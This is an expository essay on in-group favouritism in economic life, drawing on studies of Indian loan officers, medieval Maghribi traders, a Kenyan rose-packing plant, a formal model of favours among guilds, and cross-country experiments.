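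When the loan officer was one of its own members, a group received 6.5 percent more in new loans, and the number of its members who got one rose by 5.7 percent. Late payment fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 8.6 percent. This suggests officers weren't just being kind to their own people, because we would then expect the extra money to go to worse borrowers. These borrowers also had to pledge less property as security. They continued to repay better after the officer had moved on, so officers weren't hiding bad loans by replacing them with new ones.

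Fisman and colleagues think that loan officers can judge members of their own group more accurately. Officers who can tell good borrowers from bad ones have reason to vary the size of their loans more, and loans to an officer's own group did vary more. Lending to the group also rose as soon as the officer arrived, including to first-time borrowers, so the increase didn't depend on officer and borrower getting to know each other. The groups were so large that the officers' knowledge is unlikely to have come from gossip, and shared language and customs seem a more plausible source.

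The test detects only favouritism that makes an officer's loans perform worse, so it can't rule out other kinds. Still, this is good evidence that lending to insiders can benefit the borrowers and probably the bank too.

Favouritism in lending can also harm people whom no loan officer dislikes. Members of a small minority rarely get an officer from their own group, so they borrow less and build up worse repayment records, even if they are just as reliable as everyone else. A lender whose credit-scoring formula doesn't account for who made each loan will then charge them more. Fisman and colleagues conclude that matching more borrowers with officers from their own group would improve lending. A bank could do that for a minority by hiring more officers from it.

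### Merchants and their agents

Overseas trade poses a similar problem. In the eleventh century, Jewish traders known as the Maghribis, from North Africa, Sicily and Spain, did business throughout the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo could send goods to an agent in Palermo instead of sailing there himself. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

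The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribis solved this problem by forming a "coalition" whose members hired only each other as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. The rule resembles Yamagishi's group heuristic, except that Greif's merchants know why they follow it.

Merchants also have a selfish reason to punish a cheat. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 100, but would lose his fee and his reputation if he did. If his reputation will bring him future commissions worth 80, a fee of 20 is enough to keep him honest. An agent whom everyone already avoids has no future commissions to lose, so he would need a fee of 100. Each merchant therefore saves money by avoiding the cheat, even if he has no wish to avenge the victim.

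Most of the evidence comes from papers stored in a synagogue in Old Cairo. Greif's best-known example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Abūn complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters. He eventually cleared his name but had little success maintaining or extending his network, so this kind of punishment can also do lasting harm to people over a rumour.

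Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They pointed out that the Maghribis used Jewish courts and sometimes Muslim ones, formed legal partnerships, and did business with outsiders. In the published version, they argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Some traders did belong to a network of trusted associates, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

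Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. He says the works his critics cite mention only four court cases between merchants and agents, all in Jewish courts. He also says his critics misread Abūn's letter, because the word they took to mean a law court could refer to any place where people gathered.

Four cases are few, but the main published collection of these papers consists mostly of letters, with only 26 court documents, so lawsuits could have been more common than it suggests. Both sides accept that traders cared about their reputations and that courts played some part. They disagree about whether the punishment came from a closed group. Abūn's letters are clearer evidence that people shunned him than that they did so as members of a coalition.

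Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, offers a third reading based on more than 200 letters. In a "small-world network", people form local clusters, and a few ties carry news between them. Such a network could have kept distant traders honest with little help from the courts, even if they weren't one close-knit group. If so, the traders benefited from good information, and refusing outsiders added little.

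Greif himself thinks relying on the group had a drawback. In his account, Genoese merchants relied more on law, which encouraged markets in which strangers could trade, while the Maghribis had less reason to develop such institutions. His critics dispute this contrast too, because they think European merchants combined reputation and law in much the same way as the Maghribis did.

### Roses in Kenya

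In both of these cases, insiders may have been able to help one another in ways that outsiders couldn't. *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms* (Hjort, 2014) examines 924 workers at a plant in Kenya where insiders had no such advantage. They packed roses in teams of three. One worker, the supplier, prepared the flowers and passed them to two processors, who made them into bunches. About half of the workers came from the Kikuyu and allied tribes, and the rest from the Luo and allied tribes, their political rivals.

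The plant rotated workers between positions almost at random, so Hjort could compare similar workers in different teams. It paid processors for their own bunches and suppliers for the whole team's output, so a supplier who held back roses from a processor lost money too.

| Team | Share of teams | Output compared with single-group teams |
|---|---|---|
| **All three from the same group** | About a quarter | |
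| **One processor from the rival group** | About half | 5% lower |
| **Both processors from the rival group** | About a quarter | 8% lower |

On these figures, the plant produced about 4.5 percent less than it would have if every team had come from a single group. In teams with one processor from each group, the one from the supplier's group earned 24 percent more than the other. This gain was temporary, because the same worker could be the disfavoured processor in the next team. Since the two groups were about equal in size, most workers probably lost from the practice over time.

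The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from suppliers deliberately undersupplying rival processors and how much came from them working especially hard for their own group. Either way, suppliers gave up some of their own pay by treating the two groups differently.

Supervisors on a British fruit farm, by contrast, disadvantaged workers to whom they had no social ties only when doing so cost them nothing, according to Hjort's description of an earlier study by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul. So paying people for results can be enough to stop mild favouritism, but it didn't stop the suppliers in Kenya.

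### Favours that shrink the total

People can also favour insiders without being fond of them, if the jobs they control are worth having. *Favoritism* (Bramoullé and Goyal, 2016) presents a model in which everyone is selfish and knows who would do each job best. One person, the principal, comes across an opportunity and needs a partner. The opportunity is worth 1 with the best partner, the expert, and L < 1 with anyone else.

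If candidates could bid freely for the job, the expert would receive only 1 − L, the extra value the expert adds. But bargaining takes time, and if the principal and a candidate fail to agree, the opportunity disappears with probability q before anyone else can bid. When L is above one half, this risk lets the expert demand more than 1 − L. Economists call this excess a rent, and a group can keep it by hiring one of its own members.

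Suppose Ada finds a contract worth 100 if she hires Clara and 80 if she hires Ben, and q is one half.

| | Ada hires Clara | Ada hires Ben | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| **Clara** | 35 | 0 | −35 |
| **Total** | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The guild gains 15 and the town loses 20. In general, a favour costs the principal ½q(1 − L) and brings the favoured member ½qL. The group gains q(L − ½) and society loses 1 − L, so the group comes out ahead only if q is above zero and L is above one half. If candidates could bid freely (q = 0), Clara would receive 20 and Ada 80. Ada would also get 80 by hiring Ben, who would get nothing, so the guild would gain nothing from the favour. If the contract were worth only 40 in Ben's hands, the guild would lose 5 by hiring him.

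Now suppose the town consists of two guilds of 50 people each, and 100 such contracts come up. Each contract goes to a random person and best suits another random person. These are the average earnings per member, with Ada's guild first.

| | Other guild hires the best | Other guild favours its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's guild hires the best** | 100, 100 | 82, 108 |
| **Ada's guild favours its own** | 108, 82 | 90, 90 |

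This is another prisoner's dilemma between groups, although nobody fights and nobody cares about their guildmates. Each guild does better by favouring its own members, whatever the other does, but both end up poorer than if neither did.

The dilemma disappears if one guild controls most of the contracts. With the numbers above, each favour by Ada's guild gains it 15, and each favour by the other guild costs it 35. If both guilds practise favouritism, Ada's is still better off than if neither did, provided it has more than 7/3 times as many occasions to pass over a better outsider as the other guild has. Bramoullé and Goyal find that a group gains most, and society loses most, when the group controls every opportunity and never has the expert among its members. They compare this to crony capitalism, in which a ruling family controls business opportunities but has no special skill in business.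 One of their examples is the family of President Ben Ali in Tunisia, whose privileges helped to provoke the Arab Spring.

*Favoritism and firms* (2025) studies political leaders who favour their home regions. Firms in those regions show no sign of better management, more research or higher exports, and they don't report a better business environment. The evidence suggests that leaders send public money to these regions at the expense of others, which increases demand for goods and services that firms sell locally.

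In the model, Ada accepts 60, although Clara would have left her with 65, because members stop offering favours to anyone who refuses to give them. In a town of 100 people, a member of a guild of 50 gives the favour only if she values a gain at the next opportunity at least 98.5 percent as much as the same gain now. In a guild of ten, 97.3 percent is enough. Favours are easier to sustain in the smaller guild because the best candidate is more often an outsider, so members have more favours to exchange. If people favoured insiders out of fondness, favouritism would be harder to sustain in a small group, because its members would have to give up good outsiders more often.

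The other guild could threaten to retaliate by favouring its own members, but it can carry out the threat only if it is small enough to sustain favours itself. A small elite may therefore get away with favouritism when everyone else belongs to a group too large to do the same.

Bramoullé and Goyal's proof that favouritism always lowers the total depends on the assumption that everyone already knows who the expert is. In the Indian bank, officers had to find out who was a good borrower, and favouring insiders seems to have helped. The model describes cases where the group has no useful information to add.

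### Competition and conflict outside the laboratory

The laboratory contests suggested that a rival can make groupmates more cooperative, at least for a while. In *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele looked for the same effect in working life. They report that people became more trusting when they worked in firms facing more competition, lived in states where competition increased, or moved to more competitive industries. They interpret this as evidence for cultural group selection, in which cooperative habits spread because groups that have them outperform others.

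They also ran an experiment in which a group received its common pot only if it contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen group. Contributions were higher than in the ordinary game and didn't decline over time. Part of the reason may be selfish, since a person can gain by contributing when one more contribution decides whether the group gets anything.

The participants in this experiment also reported more trust in people generally, not only in their own group. A firm in a competitive industry can't take its rival's customers by force, and its workers may later find jobs with that rival. Business competition may therefore encourage cooperation without the hostility that Choi and Bowles's simulated wars required. But these findings don't show whether more trusting workers earn more.

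Fighting broke out between the Kikuyu and Luo blocs in early 2008, after a disputed presidential election. Work at the Kenyan flower plant continued, but the gap in output between mixed and single-group teams nearly doubled. In mixed teams, processors from the rival group produced less and those from the supplier's own group produced more. Suppliers had become harsher towards rivals and more generous to their own group, at least in how they shared out roses. The gap did not shrink in the nine months after the conflict ended, and the conflict's effect was especially large among young workers.

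Among the Nyangatom in Ethiopia, by contrast, men who lived near the fighting were no more parochial than other Nyangatom men. Hjort's evidence is stronger in one way, because it covers the same workers before and after the violence began. However, the conflict in Kenya was between two groups that had to share a workplace, while the Nyangatom fought people they didn't work with.

Six weeks into the conflict, the plant began paying the two processors in each team for their combined output. A supplier could no longer make one of them richer than the other by passing on more roses. In teams with one processor from each group, the 30 percent gap between the two disappeared and output rose. Output fell slightly in the other teams, where shared pay only gave the processors a reason to free-ride. The plant's total output still rose.

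Under team pay, a supplier could still hold back roses when both processors came from the rival group. These teams continued to produce 16 percent less than single-group teams.

### How much favouritism varies

These cases come from a few places, and people elsewhere may favour their groups more or less. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, put the same choices to 1,850 people online. They assigned participants to groups through a colour-identification task, then had each compete against an outsider for a bonus to make the groups matter more. Participants repeatedly chose between doing what was best for themselves and giving up a little so that another person gained more.

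The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other person was an insider. Someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would therefore be generous to insiders slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied considerably.

Favouritism was stronger where the World Bank rated government as less effective, which fits the idea that people rely on their own group when they can't rely on public institutions. But the effect was modest. A country one standard deviation higher on government effectiveness had an odds ratio about 12 percent lower, which would bring 4.6 down to about 4.0. Two other results contradicted the researchers' predictions. Favouritism was stronger in more religious countries, although they had expected religious institutions to provide security, and stronger in individualistic countries than in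 collectivist ones. With five characteristics and only 20 countries, it is hard to separate their effects.

In the 20-country study, more generous participants also favoured insiders more, the reverse of the pattern in most of Böhm and colleagues' samples. The difference may come from the measures. Every choice in the 20-country study required participants to trade off their own earnings against someone else's, and selfish people look impartial on that kind of measure.

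The researchers also tracked participants' gaze through their webcams. In 53 percent of decisions, participants never looked at which group the other person belonged to. In a final game, people who had asked to know the group gave outsiders about 10 percent less, while those who had preferred not to know showed no clear favouritism. So a large average effect can come from a part of the population that cares a lot about groups.

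Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied two rural Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live together. They interviewed nearly everyone, mapped who shared food and money with whom, and had residents play games that measured how they helped, exploited or harmed people in their own community. Favouritism differed between the two communities and among people within each. Where it appeared, it seemed to come from differing views of which group was in greater economic need rather than from group identity itself.

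If so, some apparent favouritism is an attempt to help people in need. We can check this with the earlier test of swapping membership cards. If a resident would help an equally poor member of the other group just as readily, the rule is impartial. But a resident who judges need by ethnicity alone will overlook a poor person from the supposedly richer group, much as Weber's engineer misjudged colleagues by their department's average.

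Neither study measured whether favouritism made people better off. In a country where people strongly favour insiders, doing so may protect them from a bad government, or it may make them all poorer.

### The conditions that make it worthwhile

Suppose a merchant could earn 10 more by hiring an outsider as his agent in Palermo than by hiring a fellow member, but expects to lose 15 more to cheating and lawsuits with the outsider. He does better by hiring the member. If better courts cut that extra loss to 8, he does better by hiring the outsider. Favouring insiders is profitable for him as long as the extra loss is larger than the extra earnings.

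Weak courts make outsiders risky to deal with, but members of one's own group are safer only if they can find out about one another or punish a cheat. When outsiders have more to offer, people lose more by favouring their own group. Ross and Pisor cite a study by Saumitra Jha of medieval trading ports, which were more ethnically mixed than other places but five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950. Jha's explanation is that Hindus and Muslims both gained a great deal from trade and developed lasting institutions to protect it.

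When there is a prize to capture, such as public money or a job that pays more than free bidding would allow, a group can gain by choosing one of its own members over a better candidate, provided that the member isn't too much worse and that other groups have fewer chances to do the same. Changing how people are paid can remove the gain. Bramoullé and Goyal cite a 2011 study in which managers on fixed wages favoured workers they knew socially, while managers whose pay depended on performance did not.

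People may also keep favouring insiders when none of these conditions holds. In *Ethnic Investing and the Value of Firms*, Hjort, Song and Yenkey (2021) found that investors on Kenya's stock exchange put more money into firms run by people from their own ethnic group, and earned lower risk-adjusted returns on those investments. They estimate that the total value of the listed firms could be 37 percent higher if the share of active investors who ignore ethnicity rose from 4.2 to 50 percent, with firms run by members of minorities gaining the most.
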